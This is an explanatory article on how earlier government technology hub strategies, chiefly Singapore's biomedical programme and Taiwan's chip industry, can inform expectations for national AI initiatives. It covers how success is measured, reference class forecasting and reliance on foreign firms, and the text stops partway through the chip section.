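# What past government technology hub strategies predict about national AI initiatives

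## What is a technology hub strategy, and how is its success measured?

A technology hub strategy is a government programme to make a place an international centre for a chosen technology or service. Singapore started one for biomedical science in 2000. Its government built a research campus, courted foreign drug companies and hired senior scientists from abroad, hoping to add research to the country's existing pharmaceutical manufacturing. Other governments have tried something similar with semiconductors and universities, and many are now trying it with artificial intelligence.

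"Hub" is also a marketing word, and some countries call themselves hubs when they have little more than an intention to become one. *Education hubs* (Knight, 2011) proposed a stricter definition for countries that wanted to attract foreign universities and students: "a planned effort to build a critical mass of local and international actors" who work together on teaching, training and research across borders. A single branch campus (a site abroad at which a university teaches and awards its own degrees) does not meet this definition, and neither does a single science park. The definition applies to other fields with little change. A hub needs a plan and enough domestic and foreign organisations, and those organisations must work with one another rather than only be located in the same place.

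Hub strategies are one kind of industrial policy, which *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) defines as policy that explicitly aims to change the structure of economic activity for some public goal. A tariff that protects steel mills from imports is another kind. Industrial policy is essentially a choice to promote one activity and not another, though governments usually don't announce what they are not promoting. For example, when Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (TSMC) started in 1987 to make chips that other companies had designed, Taiwan's government provided $100 million to help build its factory (Bown and Wang, *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, 2024).

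A hub is supposed to create agglomeration, the gain in productivity when firms, suppliers and specialists in one field are close together. In Silicon Valley, the usual example, companies draw on the same pool of engineers and toolmakers, and people who change jobs take ideas with them. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2008) compared existing plants in US counties that had won a large new factory with those in counties that had lost out. Five years after the factory opened, existing plants in the winning counties were 12 per cent more productive. The gain was larger for plants that shared workers and technology with the new factory. Labour costs also rose, so profits rose less than productivity.

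Sovereign AI is the newest and least settled of these terms. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects. Its *The Rise of Sovereign AI* uses a working definition of the term as a government-backed AI initiative with an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment in domestic computing power, models or data. One example is South Korea's A.X K1, a mainly Korean-language model that a consortium led by the operator SK Telecom trained with government support, on chips from the American company Nvidia. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, instead proposes defining sovereignty as a state's "agency and choice" in how it uses AI, on the grounds that self-sufficiency is out of reach for most countries. A new national data centre counts as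 sovereign AI under the CNAS definition, but under the Tony Blair Institute paper's definition, a country that rents foreign computing power on good terms and has a fallback might be more sovereign than one that owns chips it cannot replace. Not every sovereign AI project is a hub strategy, since a government may only want a secure system for its own ministries.

### The tools, and the economic case for them

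Singapore's biomedical programme used nearly every tool that governments use to set up a technology hub. Policy Links Unit's *Singapore’s Biomedical Cluster* (2021), a University of Cambridge case study, describes them. The state prepared 370 hectares of land at Tuas with roads, power and water already in place, and built Biopolis, a campus where public institutes and company laboratories sit side by side. It could fully exempt new investments that brought in high-tech skills from the 25.5 per cent corporate tax for five to ten years. It also gave grants to share the cost of global drug companies' research projects. Finally, it took equity, or part-ownership, through its investment company Bio\*One Capital, which entered a US$250 million joint venture with the Swiss firm Lonza to build a plant for biological drugs.

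The remaining tools are recruitment and training. Singapore recruited prominent foreign researchers, including the Japanese cancer scientist Yoshiaki Ito. After reaching his university's compulsory retirement age of 63, he moved to Singapore in 2002 with his whole laboratory staff. Singapore also paid for its own students to train at leading universities abroad, from undergraduate degrees to postdoctoral work.

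One reason for a government to pursue a hub strategy, rather than leave it to companies, is that clusters can be hard to start. A specialised testing laboratory may be profitable only if drug companies are nearby, while the drug companies will come only if there is a laboratory, so neither moves in even though both would do well there. Juhász and colleagues call this a coordination failure and point out that fixing it need not require a subsidy. The government could bring the parties together to commit at the same time, or offer guarantees that it never has to pay out if the investments succeed. But a government that provides land or training cannot avoid favouring one industry over another, because it must build a port in a particular place and train technicians in particular skills.

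Another reason is that in many industries unit costs fall as a producer's cumulative output grows, which economists call learning-by-doing. Bown and Wang cite an estimate that each doubling of cumulative output cut the unit cost of memory chips by 20 per cent between 1974 and 1992. At that rate, a producer with eight times a newcomer's cumulative output has doubled its output three more times, so its unit costs are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of the newcomer's. Few firms can survive for long at twice a rival's cost, and temporary support might keep a newcomer in business until its own costs fall. But a company that expects to keep all the benefit of its learning has a reason to pay for it, so the case for public money is stronger when the knowledge spreads to other firms that did not pay for it.

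Security of supply is the motive that has grown most in recent years. According to Bown and Wang, two companies made all of the world's most advanced chips at the start of this decade, TSMC with 92 per cent and South Korea's Samsung with 8 per cent. A firm that buys from the cheapest source does not account for the harm to the rest of its country if a war or an earthquake cuts that source off. This motive conflicts with the case for agglomeration. If clustering makes an industry productive, a few large centres are efficient, but supply is more secure with more and smaller ones, which would probably be more expensive. A government that cites both motives should state which one its spending is meant to serve.

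Most critics do not dispute this theory, but they doubt that officials know where the market has failed or can resist companies that lobby for the money.

### Five measures of success

Activity, such as money spent, buildings opened and agreements signed, is the easiest thing to report about a programme. Entrepreneur's *Why EDB Is Betting on World-Class Founders* reports that Singapore's Economic Development Board, which courts foreign investors, announced S$14.2 billion of fixed-asset investment commitments for 2025. Commitments are promises to build, so they come before even the spending. Activity figures help confirm that a programme exists but have few other uses.

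Output and jobs come closer to what voters care about, but gross output can overstate a firm's contribution because it includes the value of what the firm bought from others. Value added subtracts those purchases. A plant that imports $90 of ingredients and sells the pills for $100 has an output of $100 but adds at most $10 to the economy.

Measuring a country's share of the world market accounts for growth in global demand. If global demand triples and the country's sales only double, its share has fallen. But the result depends heavily on which activities are counted. The US share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2020, according to Bown and Wang, while American firms stayed at or near the top in chip design, design software and manufacturing equipment.

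Home-grown innovation means products, patents and companies that originate with local people and firms. It can lag far behind output, because a foreign-owned factory can export billions of dollars of goods invented elsewhere. It also takes a long time to develop. The first drug candidate that Singapore discovered and developed with public money entered clinical trials in 2015, fifteen years into a programme that had met its output targets from the start.

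The hardest measure of success is a programme's effect compared with what would have happened without it. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates of how often tax breaks and grants from US states and cities changed a company's decision about where to locate, expand or stay. He concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2 and 25 per cent of the firms that receive it. At least three-quarters would have decided much the same way without the incentive, and he thought many of the studies overstated the effect. National hub programmes are bigger and use more tools than a state tax break, so the range does not apply to them directly, but it does show how misleading it can be to credit a programme with everything that happened after it began.

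Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a hub, so they estimate it from a comparison group, as Greenstone and colleagues did with the losing counties. Even a good comparison can miss effects elsewhere. Building on that work, Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues found that productivity gains also reach plants hundreds of miles away that belong to the same companies. If that holds across borders, a hub full of multinationals may be passing part of its benefit to other countries. A measured effect also doesn't prove that the money was well spent. Juhász and colleagues consider a policy effective if it changes a quantity such as investment or exports. To be successful, it must also correct a real market failure without doing too much damage elsewhere.

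A hypothetical example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a country with a small medical-sensor industry launches a ten-year hub programme with a budget of $2 billion. At the start, its plants employ 4,000 people and sell $1 billion a year in a world market of $50 billion. Over the decade, ten foreign companies each open a plant with 800 workers and $400 million in annual sales, and the world market doubles to $100 billion. Local inventors bring two new products to market, both by licensing them to foreign firms. The last column of the table gives the share of the promised gain delivered, which is the actual change from the starting value divided by the targeted change.

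| Measure | Start | Target | After ten years | Share of promised gain delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity: programme money spent | $0 | $2bn | $2bn | 100% |
| Annual output | $1bn | $4bn | $5bn | 133% |
| Jobs | 4,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 133% |
| Share of world market | 2% | 4% | 5% | 150% |
| Home-grown products on sale | 0 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Annual output the programme caused | $0 | $3bn | $0.4bn | 13% |

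The last row also depends on the assumption that nine of the ten companies had already chosen the country for its port and its technicians, and would have come without a subsidy. This is plausible, because one company in ten being swayed by the subsidy is well within Bartik's range. Without the programme, output would still have reached $4.6 billion, with 11,200 jobs and 4.6 per cent of the world market, enough to meet all three of those targets. The programme cost $250,000 for each of the 8,000 new jobs, but $2.5 million for each of the 800 jobs it caused.

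Judging a programme by its output target can also understate its effect. A programme that misses the target may still have achieved a great deal if the industry would have closed without it.

### What it takes to predict a new programme from old ones

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts how Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, once worked on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. He recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Although he knew this, he had guessed 18 to 30 months like everyone else. The team finished eight years later, and schools hardly used the curriculum.

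Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, divides reference class forecasting, the method behind the expert's second answer, into three steps. The forecaster first picks a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. The forecaster then works out the distribution of their outcomes and estimates where the new project falls in it. Britain's transport ministry has used the method for road budgets. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a funder who would accept an even chance of an overrun should add 15 per cent to the estimate, or 32 per cent to reduce that chance to one in five.

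It is much harder to build a comparison class from past hub programmes than from roads. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30 past projects, and few hub programmes have both published targets and known results. The projects must also be compared on the same kind of outcome. A road has a final cost, but a hub can succeed by one measure and fail by another, so a class of hubs that met their job targets does not predict whether the next one will produce inventions. Case studies also favour famous programmes, and a class that omits those that quietly closed will overstate how well hubs perform.

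The new case also differs from the old ones. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) rules the method out for radically new designs. When the differences are smaller, a forecaster can adjust the forecast, but *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjustments can let the old bias back in, and accepts them only on strong evidence that the project really is better or worse than its predecessors. A claim to have better scientists this time would need such evidence.

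People can disagree about which reference class to use. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose objection appears in the LessWrong wiki's *Outside view*, calls this "reference class tennis". One person compares the invention of the internet with that of agriculture, another compares it with television, and neither can settle the matter. Nothing fully solves this problem, but it helps to choose the class before looking at the results, and to say which way each difference between the new case and the class should push the outcome and why.

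### Why biotechnology, chips and education

National AI programmes mostly try to obtain computing power, models and skilled people, and each of the three older fields resembles one of these more than the others. Chip factories are the closest match for AI data centres. A leading-edge plant costs about $20 billion, ages quickly, and depends on equipment from a handful of foreign suppliers. Biotechnology is closer to building models, because a government pays for research with uncertain results in a field where most leading firms are foreign. Education hubs correspond to skilled people. Knight separates hubs that seek only foreign students' fees from those that seek graduates who will stay and work, and this distinction also matters to a country that funds AI doctorates.

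The fields also cluster to a similar degree. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, found that the ten largest US clusters held 69 per cent of the country's inventors in computer science, 77 per cent in semiconductors and 59 per cent in biology. Inventors who moved to a large cluster in their own field then produced more and better patents. A government that starts without such a cluster faces a similar disadvantage in all three fields.

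Some of the governments that pursued hub strategies now have national AI initiatives too. Singapore, which Knight classed as an aspiring knowledge and innovation hub, now wants to be a "trusted hub" for AI, according to the 2026 update to its national AI strategy. The United Arab Emirates, her example of a hub for skilled workers, is now one of the two largest disclosed investors in sovereign AI in the CNAS index, along with Japan.

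## What did government biotech hubs deliver?

Singapore's biomedical programme is one of the easier hub strategies to judge, because the government published targets for it and there are now 25 years of results. The programme made Singapore a large producer of medicines but has done much less to help it develop new ones.

Singapore already had a drug industry when the programme began in 2000. The American company Schering-Plough had been manufacturing there since 1994, according to *Singapore’s biomedical sciences landscape* (2008) by Yeoh, who ran the biomedical group at the Economic Development Board. *Singapore*, a 2010 article in Issues in Science and Technology that sets out the official case for the programme, puts biomedical output in 2000 at S$6.3 billion. But foreign companies owned the important plants and did little research in them. None of the plants made biologics, the drugs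 and vaccines that manufacturers produce in living cells. The government also expected the country's electronics industry to lose ground to cheaper rivals and wanted another industry to fall back on.

### How Singapore built the industry

The industrial park at Tuas opened in 1997, three years before the programme started. The government set aside an initial US$1 billion for the Biopolis research campus, for new public institutes and for sharing the cost of drug companies' research projects. Biopolis opened in 2003 and, Yeoh reports, was full within a year. Public institutes took most of the first buildings, and the government marketed the later ones to companies. Policy Links Unit estimates from several published reports that the campus had 53 companies and about 5,600 workers by 2016.

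Attracting a single company could take years. Officials from the Economic Development Board visited Novartis in Switzerland in 2000, and a Novartis team came to Singapore the next year. The company's first employee started work in 2002. Its institute for tropical diseases, which looked for drugs against dengue and tuberculosis, opened at Biopolis in 2004.

The government also started its own companies, and two of them show how much even these depended on foreign firms. S\*BIO, founded in 2000, was meant to be Singapore's first home-grown drug discovery company. It was a joint venture with Chiron, an American biotechnology firm, and worked on some of the potential drug targets that Chiron didn't have enough staff to follow up. S\*BIO had its first drug candidate ready for clinical development in 2006.

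The other company, A-Bio, began in 2003 as a small contract manufacturer of biologics. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) hired it in 2004 to develop and produce trial batches of a vaccine, and hired it again in 2005. In 2009 GSK opened its own S$600 million vaccine plant at Tuas. Policy Links Unit treats this as a case of early public investment leading to a much larger private one. That is plausible, but GSK was already investing in Singapore in 2001, before A-Bio existed, and might have built the plant anyway. A-Bio now belongs to Luye Pharma, a Chinese company.

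### Which targets did Singapore meet?

Singapore beat its targets for production and jobs but missed its targets for research spending. The figures in the table come from Policy Links Unit.

| Target | Year due | Promised | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical manufacturing output | 2005 | S$12bn | S$18bn |
| Biomedical manufacturing output | 2015 | S$25bn | S$28bn |
| Biomedical manufacturing jobs | 2015 | 15,000 | just under 19,000 |
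| National research spending, share of GDP | 2010 | 3% | 1.9% |
| National research spending, share of GDP | 2015 | 3.5% | about 1.9% |

The 2005 result is the most impressive of these. Output grew by about S$11.7 billion from its 2000 level, roughly twice the promised S$5.7 billion. The 2015 output target was much easier to meet. Yeoh reports that output had already reached S$23 billion in 2006, so the industry needed to add only S$2 billion over the next nine years.

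Even so, meeting the target was not guaranteed, because drug output varies a lot from year to year. *Issues in Science and Technology* puts 2008 output at S$19 billion, well below Yeoh's figure for 2006. The value of a plant's output can fall when it switches from making an expensive ingredient to a cheap one, even if the plant is just as busy. Whether Singapore met an output target therefore depended partly on which year the government had picked.

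Progress towards the output and job targets also depended largely on different industries. In 2006, according to Yeoh, pharmaceuticals accounted for 91 per cent of biomedical output, while medical technology, which includes products such as hearing aids and heart valves, had 62 per cent of the jobs. That works out at about S$5.2 million of output per pharmaceutical worker and S$0.3 million per medical technology worker. A government would therefore try to attract drug companies to meet an output target, but device makers to create jobs.

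Official publicity has also confused gross output with value added. *Biopolis* (2013), a promotional article for A\*STAR, the state research agency that ran the institutes, reports that the sector contributed S$29.4 billion to Singapore's GDP in 2012. That figure is almost certainly gross output, since Policy Links Unit puts the sector's value added at only S$19.6 billion in 2019, after seven more years of growth.

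Even the lower figure was 20 per cent of all value added in Singapore's manufacturing and about 4 per cent of GDP, from an industry with 5 per cent of manufacturing jobs. Value added per worker in pharmaceuticals was about S$1.5 million, more than seven times the manufacturing average. But value added includes profits, and foreign companies own most of the big drug plants, so a good part of that money probably went to shareholders abroad.

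The industry also did little to replace electronics as an employer, though that was one of the reasons for starting it. Biomedical manufacturing employed 5,880 people in 2000 and 11,500 in 2007, according to *Sustainable Development Impacts of Investment Incentives*, a case study by the Canadian think tank IISD. The study correctly warned that the sector could never employ people on the scale of electronics. Electronics held up better than the government had feared and still employed almost 70,000 people in 2015, more than three times as many as biomedical manufacturing.

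Singapore's missed target of spending 3 per cent of GDP on research covered all fields, not only biomedicine. Policy Links Unit reports that spending peaked at 2.6 per cent in 2008, while *Issues in Science and Technology* gives 2.8 per cent for that year. Spending was well below the target in 2010 and has stayed near 2 per cent of GDP since. A government can decide how much it spends on research, but reaching 3 per cent also depended on companies spending a great deal.

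### Why did production not bring discovery?

Singapore attracted factories more easily than research, and the clearest evidence is where its biomedical researchers work. Policy Links Unit counts about 7,150 of them, with 17 per cent employed by companies and the rest by universities and public institutes. In manufacturing as a whole, companies employ an estimated 70 per cent of researchers.

| Field | Researchers | Employed by companies |
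|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 14,988 | 70% |
| All biomedical | 7,150 | 17% |
| Pharmaceuticals and biologics | 6,367 | 14% |
| Medical technology | 783 | 39% |

Some of this gap is normal, since drug research relies heavily on universities and hospitals everywhere, but the gap in pharmaceuticals is still very wide. Drug companies employed about 900 researchers and 8,600 manufacturing workers in Singapore. Most seem to have made drugs there while keeping the laboratories that invent new ones in places like Basel or New Jersey. Good land, low taxes and reliable technicians are stronger reasons to build a factory in a country than to move a research department there.

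Private spending on biomedical research in Singapore was also low. Between 2000 and 2018 the government put in about S$14.2 billion, and companies added an average of 52 cents for each public dollar. Their highest contribution was 96 cents, in 2006. Across all fields of research in Singapore, companies spent about S$1.40 to S$1.60 for each public dollar during the decade after 2008.

Some comparisons that favor Singapore are less useful than they look. Policy Links Unit calculates that Singapore has 128 biomedical researchers per 100,000 residents, against 24 in the United States. Singapore's figure is high because the government hired a lot of scientists. Counting only company researchers, it would be about 21 per 100,000.

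The agency's institutes published 1,927 biomedical papers between 2002 and 2008, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*, and had filed 216 primary patents by the end of that period. They also worked with Roche on a test for SARS, the respiratory disease that spread through Asia in 2003. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, Singapore's laboratories and companies developed several tests within months, a benefit that no output target would have captured.

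Commercial results have been weaker. Critics cited by Policy Links Unit complained that by 2016 only a few drug companies had spun out of Biopolis and only a couple of its new diagnostic tests had reached the market. More than 80 local biotech start-ups registered between 2010 and 2018, but most were tiny. Of 264 biomedical start-ups in a national database in 2020, only 20 had reached a Series A round, usually the first large venture capital investment, or a later round. Policy Links Unit considers this broadly in line with failure rates in other countries. It also acknowledges that after two decades the programme had not yet earned any revenue from drug discovery.

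The best defence of the programme is that drugs often take longer to develop than the 20 years that Policy Links Unit looked at. That is a fair point about revenue, but it does not explain the shortage of company researchers, because a company that expected good discoveries from Singapore in the 2020s would have needed people there in the 2010s.

### What happened to the foreign scientists?

Philip Yeo, who chaired A\*STAR from 2000 to 2007, believed that if he hired the best researchers in the world, the best students and junior scientists would follow them. Singapore recruited about fifty senior scientists in its effort to become the "Boston of the East", according to Progress Educational Trust's *Singapore draw for top stem cell researchers*. High pay, new laboratories and strong government support attracted them. Stem cell researchers were also drawn by a permissive law that allowed them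 to clone human embryos for research and grow them for up to 14 days.

Several of the recruits ran institutes. Edison Liu left the US National Cancer Institute to lead the Genome Institute of Singapore from 2001. David Lane, a British scientist who co-discovered a protein that suppresses tumours, led the Institute of Molecular and Cell Biology. Alan Colman, whose former company had cloned Dolly the sheep, received a S$6 million grant to move. He became chief scientist of a stem cell company with public and private backers and then ran the national stem cell consortium.

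The recruits helped build a scientific workforce quickly. The number of researchers in the biomedical programme rose from 2,150 in 2002 to more than 5,400 in 2011. The government intended its reliance on foreigners to be temporary, and by 2013 its research agency had accepted more than 1,200 doctoral scholars. But about half of the agency's scientists still came from abroad that year, according to Laborjournal's *Majulah Singapura*.

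In 2010 Singapore's government decided to "industrially align" the Biopolis institutes, which in practice pushed them to work with companies and apply for more grants. An interview with PharmaBoardroom describes the aim for 2011 to 2015 as "working with industry for economic outcomes". The change made sense from the government's side, because after ten years of heavy spending on research it had good factories but few products.

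For the scientists, it meant two years of uncertainty about their budgets, and more of them left. Policy Links Unit takes this finding from the anthropologist Michael Fischer. In *A Tale of Two Genome Institutes* (2017), Fischer also stresses how much supposedly national science projects depend on international networks. If so, an institute that loses a well-connected director may also lose some of its foreign collaborators.

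Not every departure resulted from the 2010 decision. Liu's term at the Genome Institute ended in 2011, but the date alone does not show why he left. When Colman gave up the stem cell consortium, Gawrylewski's *Singapore loses star stem cell scientist* described him as "another prominent researcher" to leave, so others had left before him. Others stayed in Singapore. Lane was still the agency's chief scientist in 2020, and Yoshiaki Ito, the cancer researcher from Japan, moved to a new institute at the National University of Singapore in 2008.

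Researchers generally blamed the losses on the length of funding, inconsistent government expectations and rule changes between funding cycles. The same problems returned in 2018, when the government cut guaranteed core funding for A\*STAR's scientists by 20 per cent. When it announced further cuts in 2019, some of the scientists considered moving abroad. Scientists who have already changed countries for a better laboratory can probably do so again. Singapore planned its research in five-year periods, but a new institute may need ten or fifteen years to produce anything a company would buy.

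### Was the programme a success?

Most assessments judge Singapore's biomedical cluster a success, but a 2019 book chapter by G. Yeo and colleagues (not Philip Yeo) called it a "not-so-successful industrial cluster" with low growth, and compared it unfavourably with the country's petrochemical complex on Jurong Island. According to Policy Links Unit, which reports this judgement, two of the writers were former civil servants and the third was a government adviser, so they were not obvious opponents of state planning.

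Policy Links Unit replies that official statistics contradict the critics. Singapore's biomedical value added grew by 9 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, against 5 per cent for manufacturing as a whole, and no other part of manufacturing grew faster. These statistics rebut complaints about growth over the whole period, but not the more common complaint that Singapore relied too much on foreigners. INSEAD (2011), a business-school case study, described the country as "over-dependent on foreign multinationals and talent" and its efforts to encourage local innovation as a mixed success.

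Cheang (2022), in *What Can Industrial Policy Do?*, goes further and argues that this dependence did harm. He accepts that Singapore's industrial policy contributed to genuine development, a notable concession from a writer in the free-market Austrian school of economics. But he believes the state's favouring of multinationals crowded out small local firms and discouraged people from starting new ones. His argument is about the whole economy, so it cannot show that the biomedical programme in particular had this effect. The shortage of large local drug companies fits his account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a country of under six million people was never likely to produce many.

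Policy Links Unit does not estimate how much of the growth the programme caused. The order of events suggests that the research campus, Biopolis, had little to do with the early success. Companies committed S$845 million to 19 projects in 2001, two years before Biopolis opened, and output passed the 2005 target in 2004, when the campus was about a year old. Policy Links Unit suggests that the existing manufacturing base may explain why growth came so early.

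The tax exemptions and the prepared land at Tuas have a better claim to having attracted companies, because they were in place in time to influence the first ones that came. Singapore had no biologics plants in 2000 and about 18 biopharmaceutical plants by 2019. Some of those companies would surely have come anyway for the stable government, patent protection and skilled workers. According to IISD's study, when many governments bid for the same investment, they may offer so much that the winner ends up worse off. Without an estimate of how many companies the incentives swayed, it is hard to say whether Singapore paid too much.

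### The industry in 2025 and 2026

Singapore's biomedical industry is still growing over the long run and still depends on foreign plants. It produced about S$39 billion of goods in 2022, up from S$36 billion in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore biomed production breaks out of slump*. The article also quotes an official figure of 2.3 per cent for the sector's share of GDP in 2022. Policy Links Unit gives 4 per cent for 2019, but the two figures may use different definitions, so they do not prove that the share has nearly halved.

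Singapore continues to attract new investment. It now has more than 60 biomedical plants, and eight of the world's ten largest biopharmaceutical companies operate there, according to the trade minister (Gan, in *Written reply to PQ on assessing biomedical sector's resilience*). AstraZeneca has begun building a US$1.5 billion plant for cancer drugs that attach a toxic compound to an antibody. Singapore attracted S$4.4 billion of investment in 2025, which should create 1,775 jobs over five years, or about S$2.5 million per job. Gan was responding to a question about recent plant closures, which he attributed to the companies' own circumstances rather than to any weakness in Singapore. He may be right, but a country that hosts foreign-owned plants is still exposed to their owners' circumstances.

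Singapore's biomedical industry is also exposed to foreign trade policy. Its output rose by 16.3 per cent in 2025, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board (2026). Much of the rise came late in the year, with output 89.8 per cent higher in October than a year earlier and 79.3 per cent higher in November. Lim (2025) reported in The Straits Times that analysts linked the jump to companies rushing out shipments before possible US tariffs.

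In October 2026 biomedical output was 35.8 per cent lower than a year earlier, the steepest fall of any part of manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *Singapore manufacturing output rises 6.1 pct in October, led by precision engineering* (2026). The immediate reasons were lower production of biologics and a change in the mix of drug ingredients. But output in October 2025 had been exceptionally high. Taking the earlier rise and this fall together, output was still roughly a fifth higher than in October 2024.

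Singapore's statisticians are used to these swings and also publish a manufacturing growth figure that excludes biomedical production. In September 2026, manufacturing grew by 3.4 per cent with biomedical production and 9 per cent without it (Low, 2026, *Singapore factory output growth slows sharply to 3.4% in September, missing forecasts*). The government built the biomedical industry partly to make the economy less dependent on electronics, but the industry has become one of the economy's least steady parts, while demand for AI hardware is now lifting electronics.

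### Would another country get the same result?

Singapore had advantages that most governments would struggle to copy. Policy Links Unit lists widespread English, very low corruption and a single party in power since the 1960s, which made it easier to keep to a plan for twenty years. The country is also small enough for a few agencies to coordinate nearly everything. Cheang calls Singapore the "best-case scenario" for industrial policy. If he is right, such a policy can succeed there but should be expected to produce weaker results in most other places.

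Other governments designed their biotech programmes differently. Germany's BioRegio contest made regions compete for federal money, Malaysia planned a new campus called BioValley near Kuala Lumpur, and Florida paid research institutes from other states to open Florida branches. None of them started with Singapore's mix of existing drug plants, tax powers and political continuity, so Singapore's figures are a poor guide to how their programmes turned out. The figures are more useful as an upper estimate. Singapore, a rich and well-run state, spent S$14 billion on biomedical research and companies still employed only 17 per cent of its researchers, so a government with less money and no drug industry should not plan on doing better.

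## How did states build chip industries, and what did they need from foreign firms?

Taiwan's chip industry began in the late 1960s, when American firms opened plants there to assemble chips with cheap labour. By 1987 Taiwan had two chipmakers with local staff and mostly local money, both of which had started with foreign technology. One of them now makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Singapore's drug industry also began with foreign plants, but foreign companies still own most of the big ones.

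Chipmaking has three main stages. Engineers design a circuit, a fabrication plant (a "fab") prints many copies of it in layers on a silicon wafer, and other workers cut the wafer into chips, which they test and package. Design accounts for roughly half of the value added and fabrication for almost a quarter, according to *Semiconductor Industry Development in Taiwan and the Philippines* (Depante and Dedase, 2026). Packaging needs the most labour and has thinner profit margins, so countries that start there usually want to move into the other stages. Waiting makes this harder, because a fab cost about $200 million in 1983 and a leading-edge one now costs roughly 100 times as much.

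### How Taiwan learned to make chips

In 1973 Taiwan's economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, merged three laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). It had 400 employees, ten with doctorates. Sun insisted that it report to his ministry rather than the science ministry, so that it would have to be useful to industry fairly soon.

A history of ITRI in the magazine Asterisk traces the chip programme to a 1974 meeting of seven men in a Taipei breakfast shop. One was Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer who had directed a laboratory at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), then a leading chipmaker. Pan proposed that ITRI license RCA's technology instead of inventing its own. Sun agreed to spend $10 million, and ITRI and RCA signed the licence in 1976.

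The training was probably the most valuable part of the deal. ITRI sent engineers to RCA's American plants for a year. One group studied chip design in New Jersey, and others learned manufacturing in Ohio, quality testing in California and equipment management in Florida. Much of the knowledge needed to run a fab is practical and unwritten, so blueprints alone would not have been enough.

The engineers opened a pilot factory in Taiwan in 1977. Within six months its yield, the share of chips that work, had reached 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in RCA's own factories. ITRI had deliberately chosen an easy product, chips for electronic watches. Their smallest features were 7.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, while the most advanced computers of the time needed chips with 3-micron features.

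ITRI was a research institute and could not pay for a full-sized factory, so in 1980 it set up United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) with private investors. ITRI gave UMC the pilot plant, the manufacturing instructions and some of its best engineers. By 1985 UMC was the most profitable company in Taiwan.

In 1983 Taiwan's government began a five-year plan to develop very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which meant chips with more than 100,000 elements. Senior officials had objected that it cost too much and that local firms weren't ready. Depante and Dedase credit the decision to a panel of foreign advisers with direct access to Taiwan's leaders, and especially to Bob Evans, an executive at IBM. Morris Chang, who later became ITRI's president, doubted that Taiwanese VLSI chips could compete abroad. He turned the programme into a company that would manufacture chips for other firms.

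Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) opened in 1987. The state put up 49 per cent of its initial capital, domestic investors 27 per cent and the Dutch electronics company Philips 24 per cent. Philips also transferred its very-large-scale integration (VLSI) technology, and the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) provided workers and training.

ITRI aimed for 15 per cent of its staff to leave each year, and about 85 per cent of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. By the late 1990s, around 40 per cent of managers in the nearby Hsinchu Science Park had worked at the institute. Other countries would find some of this hard to copy, because Taiwanese graduates could work at ITRI for four years in place of military service, which brought it about 400 of the best engineering graduates every year.

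The companies eventually outgrew the institute. When ITRI began developing more advanced chips in 1990, UMC's chairman complained about subsidised competition, although UMC had started with a free factory. The government ended ITRI's guaranteed annual budget in 1993.

### Why did making other companies' chips work?

A Taiwanese company selling chips of its own design would have had to beat American and Japanese firms at design, manufacturing and marketing. France had tried something like this with its Plan Calcul, which subsidised companies to compete with IBM in advanced computing, but they never reached a competitive scale. TSMC only had to be good at manufacturing, and the pilot factory had already provided some evidence that Taiwan could manufacture chips well.

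Contract manufacturing also created new customers, because a small team of designers could now sell a chip without first paying for a fab. "Fabless" firms, which design chips but do not make them, now account for about 90 per cent of semiconductor companies and a third of the industry's revenue, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026). By combining fabless firms' orders, TSMC could fill bigger factories and gain experience faster than a company that relied on sales of its own chips.

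A contract manufacturer is also a safer partner for a foreign firm, because it doesn't sell chips that compete with its customers' chips. Philips had more reason than most to help, since it owned part of TSMC and needed someone to manufacture the chips it designed. Bown and Wang add that, from 1995, stronger international protection of patents and trade secrets made designers less afraid that a factory would pass their secrets to a rival.

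Even so, the plan could easily have failed. In 1987, few firms designed chips without owning a fab, so TSMC was betting on a market that barely existed. A government that copied the plan today would instead have to compete with TSMC.

### Japan and Korea also relied on foreign technology

Japan's government controlled the import of chip technology from the 1950s. Its industry ministry, MITI, decided which companies could buy a foreign licence and guaranteed their payments, which helped firms little known in the West. In 40 per cent of cases it also made the parties change the agreement in the Japanese firm's favour.

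The better-known VLSI project came much later, from 1976 to 1979. It brought Japanese chipmakers together to share research and avoid paying for the same work twice. By 1990 five of the world's ten largest chip companies were Japanese, but the project was not the only reason. Many of the firms belonged to conglomerates that included a large bank, so they could keep building factories during slumps when American companies had to stop. They also used many of their chips in their own computers and other electronics.

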